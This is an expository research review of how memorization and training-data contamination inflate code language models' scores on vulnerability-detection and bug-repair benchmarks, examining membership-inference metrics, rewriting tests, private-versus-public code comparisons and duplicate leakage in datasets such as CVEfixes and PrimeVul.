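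NLL(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low NLL means the model predicted the text well. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL and so ranks texts in the same order.

Min-K% probability uses only the tokens the model found hardest. If L is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of tokens in L, then

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ_{xᵢ ∈ L} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

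The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model, while memorized text contains none.

Suppose a model gives the five tokens in a line the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The last might be a variable name that only this project uses. The NLL is 0.69, and Min-20%, which here uses only the last token, is log 0.1, or −2.30. If the model had memorized the line and gave the last token a probability of 0.7, the NLL would fall to 0.30. The least likely token would then be the one at 0.5, so Min-20% would rise to −0.69.

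A further measure, n-gram accuracy, uses the model's own output. The tester gives the model the text up to some starting point, lets it write the next *n* tokens, and checks whether they match the original exactly:

Aₙ(x) = (starting points where all *n* tokens match) / (starting points tried)

If the model matches the next five tokens at four of five starting points, its 5-gram accuracy is 80%. This metric is a completion probe that tests short completions at points throughout a file.

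### Old bug collections against new code

Ramos and colleagues measured NLL and 5-gram accuracy for nine open models. For each bug in five benchmarks, they tested the models on the fixed version of the file, since a model that had memorized the solution would have memorized that version. They compared the results with those for Java and Python files from GitHub repositories created in 2024, after removing code that also appeared in older repositories. The benchmarks contain general software bugs, so the results apply to vulnerability benchmarks only by analogy.

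Defects4J stood out. Some of the 5-gram accuracies were:

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java (2023) | New Java code (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Code Llama 7B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 51% | 47% | 47% |

The last column shows why a high score alone is weak evidence of memorization. Across the nine models, 5-gram accuracy on code from 2024 averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python. Loops, null checks and error returns follow the same few patterns in thousands of projects, so boilerplate looks memorized on all these measures.

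The differences between models are more informative. Defects4J comes from well-known projects with tidy code, which could make it easier for any model to predict. That could explain why StarCoder2 scored 4 points higher on Defects4J than on new code, but it hardly explains why CodeGen-Multi scored 34 points higher on the same files. CodeGen-Multi's NLL was also much lower on Defects4J (0.15) than on new Java code (0.85). When Ramos and colleagues gave it the first 11 lines of an excerpt from one fixed file, it wrote the next 12 exactly, including a programmer's comment about capping growth at 20%. CodeGen-Multi had very probably memorized much of the benchmark.

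StarCoder2 seems to have memorized little of Defects4J, even though it trained on The Stack, which contains most of the benchmark's repositories. It predicted Defects4J only slightly better than new code.

A high score leaves some doubt about whether the model memorized the buggy file or the fixed one. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained on the buggy file would score well on both. Low accuracy doesn't rule out memorization either. Llama 3.1 70B failed one 5-gram only because it put a line break after an opening bracket. A recent benchmark can also contain old code. SWE-bench Lite came out in 2023 but was unusually predictable for CodeGen-Multi, a model from 2022, because some of its fixes date from 2017.

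Ramos and colleagues conclude that newer models with more training data memorize less. Llama 3.1's small gaps between old and new code support this. But in their regression, 5-gram accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points for each extra trillion training tokens, which would suggest more memorization if high accuracy were taken as a sign of it. Accuracy probably rose because a model with more training predicts all code better, including code it has never seen. Ramos and colleagues collected no new code in C or C++, the languages of most vulnerability datasets, so CodeGen-Multi's 60% score on BugsC++ has no baseline.

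### How well membership inference works on code

To measure the accuracy of these methods, researchers need code that they know was or was not in a model's training data. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a collection, CodeSnitch, with 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from the public training collections of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. The other half come from popular GitHub projects created after 1 January 2024 and from commits made after that date, too late for the eight tested models to have trained on them.

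They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen seen function higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On the Python functions, averaged over the eight models, perplexity reached 0.612 and Min-K% reached 0.608 with K at 30. Only ReCaLL did much better, at 0.796. It measures how much a text's probability changes when the tester puts unseen code in front of it. On C++ functions, with StarCoder2 7B, perplexity reached only 0.541, while ReCaLL reached 0.857.

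An AUC of 0.61 is too low to pick out individual test items. If the tester sets the threshold so that 5% of unseen functions are wrongly flagged, perplexity correctly flags 10.6% of the seen ones. If a model trained on ten of a benchmark's 1,000 functions, perplexity would flag about one of the ten, along with about 50 that the model had never seen. ReCaLL would flag about three of the ten, also with about 50 false alarms.

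Li and colleagues explain the weak results partly by the grammar of code. In Python, `in` almost always follows `for` and a variable name, so the model gives it a high probability whether or not the function was in the training data. Perplexity averages over many such tokens. Min-K% ignores these easy tokens, but the hardest token is often a variable name at its first appearance, which has a low probability in either case because the programmer could have chosen many names. Perplexity also worked less well on shorter functions. For StarCoder2 7B, its AUC was 0.615 on functions of 200 to 300 tokens and 0.536 on functions of 100 to 200 tokens, and many security fixes are much shorter than that.

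The signal grew with model size. In the DeepSeek-Coder family, perplexity's AUC rose from 0.568 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.634 at 33 billion. Larger models probably memorize more of their training data, so these methods might work better on today's leading models if testers could apply them.

### When the test detects age instead of membership

All the seen functions in CodeSnitch are older than the unseen ones. New projects call new libraries and use new names, which an older model predicts less well for reasons unrelated to whether it trained on a particular function. Test scores split by date have the same problem.

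In a 2026 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues measured this effect. They kept 600 seen functions fixed and paired them with unseen functions from three periods:

| Unseen functions from | Perplexity | Min-30% | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original collection | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.679 |
| 2026 | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.730 |

The models and the seen functions were the same in every row, so perplexity's large apparent improvement comes only from the unseen code, which became newer and less familiar to the models. A tester who used only the 2026 functions would conclude that perplexity detects membership fairly well, even though much of its success comes from distinguishing old code from new.

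ReCaLL's lead may have a similar cause. The code that Li and colleagues placed before each function came from the same recent projects as the unseen functions. It shared runs of four or more tokens with the unseen functions but none with the seen ones, so it could have made the unseen functions easier to predict simply by resembling them. When Li and colleagues used code from other projects instead, the AUC with StarCoder2 7B changed only from 0.830 to 0.829. But those projects were also recent, so the test did not separate the effect of membership from the effect of the code's age.

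The Code Llama results are another reason for caution. These models had the highest perplexity AUCs of the eight, about 0.65, but Li and colleagues could not confirm that they had trained on the functions labelled as seen. They may well have trained on the same GitHub projects. If they did not, differences in the code's style and age alone can produce a higher AUC than real membership did for the other models.

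Zhou and colleagues ran a test in which age should matter less. They took 1,300 benchmark samples from their manual labelling, half with a confirmed copy in StarCoder's training data and half without, and ranked them by the model's perplexity, which should be lower for leaked samples. Only 40% to 50% of the samples with the lowest perplexity were leaked, which is no better than guessing. Among the samples with the highest perplexity, leaked ones were more common.

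Both halves came from the same pool of benchmarks, so they probably differed less in age than the two halves of CodeSnitch, which may be why the signal disappeared. The test was also hard because the samples mixed languages and formats, which affect perplexity whether or not the model has seen the text. Another difficulty was that the search had flagged even the samples without copies, so they resembled something in the training data. Some may have had an exact copy inside a longer file, which the search would have missed.

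### Closed models and fine-tuned models

NLL, Min-K% and ReCaLL all need the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text the tester chooses. Companies that sell access to a model through an interface generally don't reveal these probabilities. Ramos and colleagues left closed models out for that reason, so their results don't cover the systems that score highest on security tests. Testers of a closed model also lack a set of texts known to be in its training data, so they can't choose a threshold or estimate the error rate.

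N-gram accuracy needs only the model's output, so a tester could in principle measure it on a closed model. Ramos and colleagues doubted that it would be informative for models further trained for conversation. When asked to continue a file, such a model may comment on it or tidy it up instead, so failure to reproduce the text would be weak evidence that the model does not remember it.

Some papers report far better accuracy, but on an easier problem. In *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Code Llama 7B on known programming problems and then tried to tell those problems from others. Their method makes 11 harmless changes to the start of a program, such as adding a loop that never runs, and measures how much the model's completions vary. The completions should vary less for a program the model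 trained on. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.95 on APPS and 0.97 on HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

When Li and colleagues tried the same method on the original training data of eight code models, the average AUC was 0.565. Jiang and colleagues had trained their model five times on a small dataset, whereas a model's original training usually includes a given file only once, among hundreds of millions. They also assumed the attacker already knew a fifth of the fine-tuning data and could use it to train the classifier.

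The same distinction applies to models that researchers fine-tune to predict vulnerabilities. A membership attack on such a model tries to determine whether a function was among the labelled examples used for fine-tuning. Whoever fine-tuned the model can check this directly by comparing the training and test sets, and a successful attack doesn't show what data the underlying model was trained on before fine-tuning.

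## Renaming and rewriting known vulnerable code

Membership inference is rarely possible on closed models, but a perturbation test requires only the model's answers. For example, a tester can rename the variables in a test item and check whether the model still solves it. Renaming variables doesn't change how a program behaves, so a model that works out its answer from the code should do almost as well as before, while a model that recalls the answer may fail without the original names.

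Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, ran this kind of test on eight open code models and 19 benchmarks, six of them for vulnerability detection. They hypothesized that performance drops abruptly under small changes when a model has memorized an item, but declines gradually when it understands the item. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC article too recent to be in its training data. As they corrupted the text more heavily, its completions of the poem suddenly got much worse, while those of the article worsened gradually.

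### The sensitivity score

For each test item, Djiré and colleagues made five altered versions, each changed more than the one before. When the item was code, they replaced variable names with random ones, and renamed more variables at each level. When it was a programming problem described in prose, they used a language model to paraphrase it. The tested model answered every version three times, and the average score of the three answers became the score for that level. If *P*ₖ is the score at level *k*, with level 0 the original, then

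sensitivity = max (*P*ₖ − *P*ₖ₊₁), for *k* = 0 to 4

This is the largest drop in score between two consecutive levels. (This definition follows the paper's algorithm, which uses a performance score. The paper's equation uses the distance from a correct answer instead, which would pick out the largest improvement.) The researchers repeated the process three times and averaged the results.

Two invented items show what the formula rewards:

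| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradual | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Both items lose 0.7 in total, but the first is four times as sensitive because it loses most of that in one step. According to the hypothesis, the model has probably memorized the first item.

One result supports this reading. StarCoder2 had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS programming problems, far higher than the other models, and its developers had included APPS in its training data. But Djiré and colleagues list another benchmark, CodeContest, in the same training data, and StarCoder2's sensitivity did not stand out there. They also concede that a model can have high sensitivity without having memorized anything, because a model that barely knows how to solve a problem may succeed on the original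 wording and fail on the next version.

### Low scores on CVEfixes

The results for vulnerability detection and bug repair were:

| Benchmark | Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CVEfixes | Vulnerability detection | Below 0.1 |
| VulDetectBench, VulnPatchPairs, Devign, ReVeal, DiverseVul | Vulnerability detection | 0.4–0.8 |
| Defects4J | Bug repair | 0.2–0.4 |
| QuixBugs, ConDefects | Bug repair | 0.5–0.8 |

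Researchers have long suspected that CVEfixes and Defects4J are in models' training data, so Djiré and colleagues expected high sensitivity on both. But sensitivity on CVEfixes was below 0.1 for all eight models. The researchers suggest that the models have a "strong, generalized understanding of common vulnerability patterns" and have not simply memorized individual CVEs.

That conclusion needs evidence that the models could detect the vulnerabilities at all, and Djiré and colleagues report no detection accuracy for CVEfixes. Without it, a low sensitivity is hard to interpret, because a score that starts near the minimum can't fall much.

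A detector that answers "vulnerable" to everything is right half the time on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Renaming never changes its answer, so its sensitivity is zero on every item. A detector that tosses a coin for each answer is also right half the time, but its scores vary from level to level. With six versions and three answers to each, its sensitivity would average about 0.5. If it instead tossed one coin per version and gave the same answer all three times, the average would be 0.89. None of these detectors has memorized or understood any code, yet their sensitivities span the whole range that Djiré and colleagues found for security benchmarks.

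Models of this size may detect vulnerabilities no better than chance. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined C and C++ functions from CVEfixes, DiverseVul and PrimeVul and paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 28% of the vulnerable functions and 25% of the patched ones. Its accuracy was 48%, whereas answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored about 57%. The sensitivity study did not include Qwen3-8B, but one of its eight models comes from the same family.

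The models could therefore have produced the CVEfixes result by mostly giving the same answer. That does not explain why they scored 0.4 or more on DiverseVul, which also consists of functions from vulnerability-fixing commits. Generalization does not explain the difference either, since a model that understood common vulnerability patterns should be about as stable on both datasets. The most likely cause is a difference in how the two tests presented the code or scored the answers. For example, one test may have used longer samples, in which renaming a few variables matters less.

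Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that renaming may also be too weak to disturb recall. If a tester renames only the variables in the Heartbleed function, it is still called `dtls1_process_heartbeat` and still calls the same OpenSSL functions, which is enough for a model to recognise it. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on a great many copies of an item may learn to recall it despite small changes. In that case the most thoroughly memorized items would have low sensitivity, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

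The Defects4J result also suggests that sensitivity does not measure memorization. In the completion probes, GPT-4o reproduced the original bug far more often on Defects4J than on the newer ConDefects, so Defects4J should have had the higher sensitivity score. It scored lowest of the repair benchmarks, while ConDefects had a median of about 0.7. GPT-4o was not in the sensitivity study, but Code Llama was, and Ramos and colleagues had found that a smaller version of Code Llama predicted Defects4J better than new Java code. Djiré and colleagues attribute the high ConDefects scores to the difficulty of its bugs, which could also explain much of the table.

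### Rewriting old and new bugs

A stronger design applies the same changes to old and new code. If a model's score falls only on the old code, general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to be the cause. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, with Defects4J as the older benchmark and GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from January to October 2023, as the newer one. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that should not affect whether the program under test succeeds, then checking that it still does. Both benchmarks contain general bugs, not vulnerabilities.

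They used nine kinds of change, chosen because people had rated them as natural. Some replaced names with synonyms, and others rewrote the structure of the code, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or nesting an `else if`:

```java
if (a) { x(); } else if (b) { y(); }
if (a) { x(); } else { if (b) { y(); } }
```

Each model received the faulty function with a failing test and its error trace, and tried to repair the original and the rewritten version ten times each. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of its patches passed all the project's tests. The results cover only bugs that the model had fixed at least once in their original form:

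| Model | Defects4J bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change (points) | GitBug-Java bugs | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 | 37 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 | 17 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 | 15 | −8.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 | – | – |
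| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 | – | – |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 | – | – |

Selecting the bugs this way exaggerates the drops. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt. It will fix the bug at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and the bug enters the table only if it does. Bugs like this that enter the table will average a 12.5% success rate in the original runs and 5% in new runs, even if nobody changes the code. That difference is almost as large as StarCoder2's drop. The bias is much smaller for Claude and GPT-4o, which solved most of their bugs repeatedly. Testing the models on the original bugs again would show how large the bias is for each.

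Some drops on individual bugs are too large to be chance. Claude fixed Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the rewritten code.

The two benchmarks together give a rough estimate of the effect of memory. Let *S* be the success rate on original code and *S*′ the rate on rewritten code. The extra drop on old code is

(*S*ₒₗₔ − *S*′ₒₗₔ) − (*S*ₙₑ𝓌 − *S*′ₙₑ𝓌)

The estimate is 5.8 points for GPT-4o (4.0 + 1.8), 5.2 points for Claude and −2.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, which lost more on the new bugs than on the old ones. It assumes that rewriting removes any benefit of memory and otherwise affects old and new code equally. If models can still recognise the rewritten bugs, the true effect is larger.

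The GitBug-Java figures are also unreliable, because they rest on 15 to 37 bugs and none of the three changes is statistically significant. The benchmark may also have been in the models' training data. De Koning and colleagues describe its bugs as later than the models' training cutoffs, but the cutoffs they list, October 2023 for the two GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude, fall at or after the end of the period the bugs come from.

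They looked for a second sign of memory in the four open models using negative log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, greater predictability went with larger drops. The rank correlations ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 to 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result was not statistically significant. The strongest significant correlation, 0.30 for Gemma 2, accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank. Predictable bugs may also be easier to fix, and the largest drops came on bugs that the models had usually fixed, where there was the most room for a drop.

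For three of the four models, drops also grew on the code they predicted worst, which De Koning and colleagues attribute to unstable answers on unfamiliar code. A large drop can therefore come from either very familiar or very unfamiliar code. Djiré and colleagues conceded the same ambiguity in their sensitivity score. The likelihood helps to tell these cases apart, but it is unavailable for most closed models.

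The nested `else if` was the change most often linked to failures by Claude and GPT-4o. Renaming alone clearly affected only Gemma 2, though it made some structural changes more harmful. This strengthens the suspicion that renaming was too weak a test for CVEfixes, although random names alter code more than synonyms do.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

Detection tests usually score only the verdict, but a model can correctly call a function vulnerable without being able to locate the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to explain their verdicts on 114 real CVEs and the patched versions of the same code. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause, and 30.3% of correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to a `sprintf`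 call, and described the `strncpy` call that contained the flaw as good practice.

A model would behave this way if it had memorized only a function's label, but also if it guessed or treated every function with risky string operations as suspect.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether models still explain flaws correctly after superficial changes to the code. Real CVEs are hard to rewrite automatically without altering the flaw because they depend on code in many other places. The researchers therefore used 100 programs from Juliet, a public collection of small synthetic programs with known flaws. They first removed comments and names that gave away the answer. Then they applied changes from a set of 26, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, but left the lines that caused the flaw untouched. Every altered program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its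 meaning had not changed.

They scored the models by a version of F1 in which a detected flaw counts only if the explanation is right:

| | Original | Rewritten | Original, flaw type given | Rewritten, flaw type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |

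The average halved when the models had to find the flaw unaided. Lost recall could be part of the reason, since the models may well have trained on Juliet. But Gemini could still analyse the rewritten programs, and it explained most of them correctly when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. When the prompt didn't, the added code and odd names probably drew its attention to the wrong places.

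Claude was an exception when given the flaw type, because it did better on the rewritten code. Lu and colleagues note that the model recognised the artificial changes, and suspect that its training had prepared it for them. A simpler explanation is that it reported more flaws after the rewriting. It found 79% of the vulnerable programs, up from 52%, but its precision fell from 51% to 46%.

Lu and colleagues showed that explanations are fragile, but they had no newly written programs for comparison, so their result does not show how much of the fragility comes from memorization.

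### Detectors that also flag the patched version

Developer patches offer another way to expose a shallow detector. A patch removes the flaw, usually in a few lines, so the correct answer changes while the function looks almost the same.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities, training them on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated safe ones. On a test with the same kind of mixture, Qwen3-8B flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the safe ones. On a test where the safe functions were patched versions of vulnerable ones, it flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the patched ones. The other four models flagged 94% to 95% of the patched functions.

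The models had learned what sort of function tends to be vulnerable and ignored whether the flaw was there, a failure called the "semantic trap". Models trained on vulnerable functions and their patched versions did little better, with between 56% and 58% accuracy on such pairs. A detector that always answered "vulnerable" would score about the same.

Memorization during fine-tuning may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues built both datasets from the same vulnerable functions. Qwen3-8B's answers had no randomness, so it would have flagged the same share of vulnerable functions in both test sets if the functions had been the same. It flagged 84% in one and 97% in the other, so the test sets must differ. If Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the second test would have been in the model's training data,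 labelled "vulnerable". A model that remembered those functions would also flag the patched versions, because they are nearly identical.

Changes that preserved the flaw had a smaller effect. Huang and colleagues made seven altered versions of each test function, for instance with random parameter names, irrelevant comments or extra line breaks. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained to give only a verdict. For models trained to write out their reasoning first, it mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points and sometimes rose slightly.

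The reasoning models may be more robust to renaming, but their accuracy on the vulnerable and patched pairs was only 52% to 54%, which again left little room for it to fall. Huang and colleagues raise this floor effect when discussing a different result, that these models' scores appear not to depend on patch size, but it applies equally to the renaming test.

### Separating recall from reliance on names

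Renaming the variables in a function can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, either because the model memorized that particular function or because it relies on names in general, for example by associating a variable called `user_input` with danger. A model that relies on names will also do so on code it has never seen, so only memorization makes a score on public vulnerabilities a poor guide to performance on new code with ordinary names. Reliance on names matters more when a programmer chooses unusual names or an attacker chooses misleading ones.

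Three tests together can help to tell them apart:

| How the model reaches its answer | Old code, renamed | New code, renamed | Old code, flaw removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the item | Score falls if the names were needed for recall | No fall, as there is nothing to recall | May still report the old flaw |
| Relies on names and surface patterns | Score falls | Score falls | Probably still calls the code vulnerable |
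| Analyses the code | Little change | Little change | Finds that the flaw is gone |

Real models mix these methods, so the pattern will rarely be as clear as it is in the table. The table still shows why renaming old code is not enough by itself. It also shows why testing a model on a patched version can reveal that the model ignores the flaw, but not whether memorization is the cause.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found a more direct sign of recall. They gave models short programs and asked them to predict each program's output for a given input. Renaming should not matter, since the model is given the whole program. But when the researchers replaced the names in a set of competition programs with confusingly similar strings, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7%, and DeepSeek V3's from 99.3% to 91.8%.

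To find out whether memory was involved, Le and colleagues kept the programs but changed the inputs so that the correct outputs were different. They counted how often a model still gave the output recorded in the original dataset, which a model that followed the program would be unlikely to give. They excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be luck.

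On the competition programs, GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases with the original names, 5 with confusingly similar names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. The original names seem to have helped these models retrieve stored answers. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs, although renaming had lowered its score by more than 7 points, so that drop probably came from reliance on names.

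The same method would suit known vulnerabilities. A tester could apply the developer patch to a famous function, plant a different flaw elsewhere in it, and ask the model what is wrong. If the model reported the original check as missing, even though the patch had added it, recall would be the most likely explanation. A model that relied on surface patterns might also call the function vulnerable, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to name the flaw from the CVE record.

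## Scores on code a model could have seen and code it could not

A model may still recognise a vulnerable function after a tester has rewritten it. A more direct test compares the model's scores on public vulnerabilities with its scores on vulnerabilities it cannot have trained on, because the code is private or appeared after the training cutoff. However, the two groups contain different bugs, so a gap in scores may come from differences between the bugs and not from memory.

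### Public projects against one private system

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on public and private Java code. The researchers had access to private code with known flaws because some of them work at CQSE, a company that sells Teamscale, a tool for monitoring code quality.

The public set has 100 vulnerabilities from CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark of open-source projects that each contain one flaw with a CVE number. The private set has 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale itself, a system of 1.7 million lines. CQSE recorded these flaws in its internal issue tracker and never published them. Security experts confirmed each flaw.

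For each vulnerability, the model received the full pre-fix text of every file that the fix changed. It had to list the vulnerabilities it found and name the methods (functions belonging to a Java class) involved in each. In one public example, a library for unpacking zip archives failed to check for file names containing `..`, so an archive could write files outside the intended folder. The fix changed only the method `process`, and the model had to name that method.

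A vulnerability counted as found if the model named at least one method that the fix had changed. Every reported vulnerability that included none of those methods counted as a false alarm. Recall is the share of vulnerabilities found, and precision is the number found divided by that number plus the false alarms. The table gives each score in percent on the public set and then on the private one, with an asterisk where the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05):

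| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 → 22* | 75 → 40* | 57 → 28* |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 → 26* | 74 → 57 | 51 → 35* |
| GPT-4o | 67 → 45* | 76 → 57* | 71 → 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65 → 43 | 42 → 26 | 51 → 32 |
| o3-mini | 62 → 36* | 68 → 46* | 65 → 40* |
| Average | 56 → 34 | 67 → 45 | 59 → 37 |

Average F1 fell by about 20 points and average precision fell from 56% to 34%. The fall in precision was significant for four of the five models, and the fall in F1 for three.

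Dozono and colleagues used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the results from both sets together to check whether one set ranks higher than chance would explain. They ran it 15 times, once for each combination of model and measure, without adjusting for the number of tests. Under the strictest common adjustment, which divides the significance threshold by 15, four results would remain significant: all three measures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and precision for o3-mini.

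All five models did worse on the private code, but they were all tested on the same 35 private flaws. If those flaws are unusually hard, every model will do badly on them, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What else could explain the fall

Dozono and colleagues call their results "strong evidence" that contamination inflates scores. Their test shows that the scores differ, but not why.

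Average recall was 67% on the public flaws and 45% on the private ones. If memorization explains the whole gap, the models would have found 45% of the public flaws without it. Assuming they found every flaw they had memorized, the inflation formula gives a minimum memorized share of 0.22 / 0.55, or 40%, of the public set. That is possible for well-documented flaws in popular projects, but the researchers ran no completion probe or other test of memorization that could confirm it.

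The different mix of flaws in the two sets does not explain the fall in recall. Dozono and colleagues sorted the flaws into two broad classes, access control and injection (where an attacker's input ends up running as code or commands). Access control makes up 46% of the public set and 71% of the private one. In the public set, the models did better on access-control flaws, with an average recall of 72% against 63% for injection. If the public set had the private set's mix, its average recall would rise from 67% to about 70%, and the gap between the sets would widen slightly.

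However, the public and private flaws differ more than their shared class names suggest. All 46 public access-control flaws are path traversals, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder, as in the zip example. The private access-control flaws are not labelled as precisely and could include missing permission checks, which a model can recognise only if it knows who should be allowed to do what. Scores also fell most on access control. GPT-4o's F1 dropped from 80% to 45% on this class and rose from 63% to 67% on injection. Memorization could produce this pattern only if GPT-4o remembered path traversals much better than injection flaws. But the private injection group has only 10 flaws, so each one changes recall by 10 points.

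The labels may also have made one set easier, because a fix that changes more methods gives the model more correct answers. In a file with 20 methods, a random guess is right 5% of the time if the fix changes one method and 20% of the time if it changes four. Dozono and colleagues do not report how many methods the fixes changed in either set. They do note that developers can sometimes fix a flaw either in the method that contains it or in the method that calls it, and a model that names the one they left unchanged gets no credit. CQSE's developers may make that choice differently from the maintainers of 100 separate projects.

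Testing on private code also removes a model's familiarity with the project, as well as its memory of particular flaws. A model trained on an open-source project may know what its helper functions do even when the prompt leaves them out, which would help it find unpublished flaws in that project as much as published ones. The whole gap between public and private scores matters to a company deciding whether to use a model on its own code. Only the part that comes from training on the test items counts as inflation, though, and the study can't separate that part from the rest.

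The private flaws also all come from Teamscale, which one team wrote in a fairly consistent style. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, so they call their work a case study.

### The same public flaws split by year

Dozono and colleagues also split the public set by date, which avoids the comparison with Teamscale. The older group had 81 flaws with CVE records from before 2023, and the newer group had 19 from 2023 onwards. Every model had a lower F1 on the newer group, by 13 points on average, but only three of the 15 differences were significant: recall for GPT-4o, and recall and F1 for o3-mini. They call this result inconclusive.

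The dates weaken the comparison further, because the models could have trained on nearly all of the newer CVEs as well as the older ones. Eighteen of the 19 newer CVEs are from 2023. The stated cutoffs are October 2023 for the two OpenAI models, November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and April and October 2024 for the two Claude models. So at least 18 of the newer flaws were public before both Claude models' cutoffs, and probably most were public before the other cutoffs too.

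The two OpenAI models, which have the earliest training cutoffs, lost the most (18 and 26 points of F1), while the Claude models lost 11 and 5. Memorization would produce this pattern if many of the CVEs came from the last months of 2023. But Gemini's cutoff is only a month later than the OpenAI models', and it lost 5 points. The sample is also small. GPT-4o found 11 of the 19 newer flaws, about four fewer than it would have found at its rate on the older ones.

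### Duplicates inside vulnerability datasets

Researchers had begun to split vulnerabilities by date before this, to deal with a different kind of leakage. Many detectors are models that researchers fine-tune on one part of a labelled dataset and test on another. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked whether the parts overlapped in four widely used datasets. They removed spaces and line breaks and looked for vulnerable test functions that were identical to a function in the training part:

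| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions also in the training part |
|---|---|
| CVEfixes | 18.9% |
| Big-Vul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| Devign (CodeXGLUE version) | 0.6% |

DiverseVul's deduplication did not ignore spacing, so copies that differed only in spacing remained. Big-Vul included some functions twice, as the versions before and after a commit, with identical text but opposite labels.

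A random split can also let the model train on later code than it is tested on, a problem Ding and colleagues call "time travel." The training set may contain the repaired version of a function while the test set contains the older, vulnerable version. When a commit fixes the same mistake in several functions, the split may also put some of them in each set, so the model is tested on nearly the same answer it trained on.

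Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid both problems. They merged four earlier datasets, removed duplicates, and sorted the functions by commit date. They used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning, and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set. StarCoder2, fine-tuned on Big-Vul, had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul's test set and 3% on PrimeVul's. When they fine-tuned it on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul's test set was 18%.

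Leakage can't explain the whole difference, because PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and only 2.7% of its test functions are vulnerable, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Still, the result shows that a score on one of the older datasets is a poor predictor of how well a detector will do on later code.

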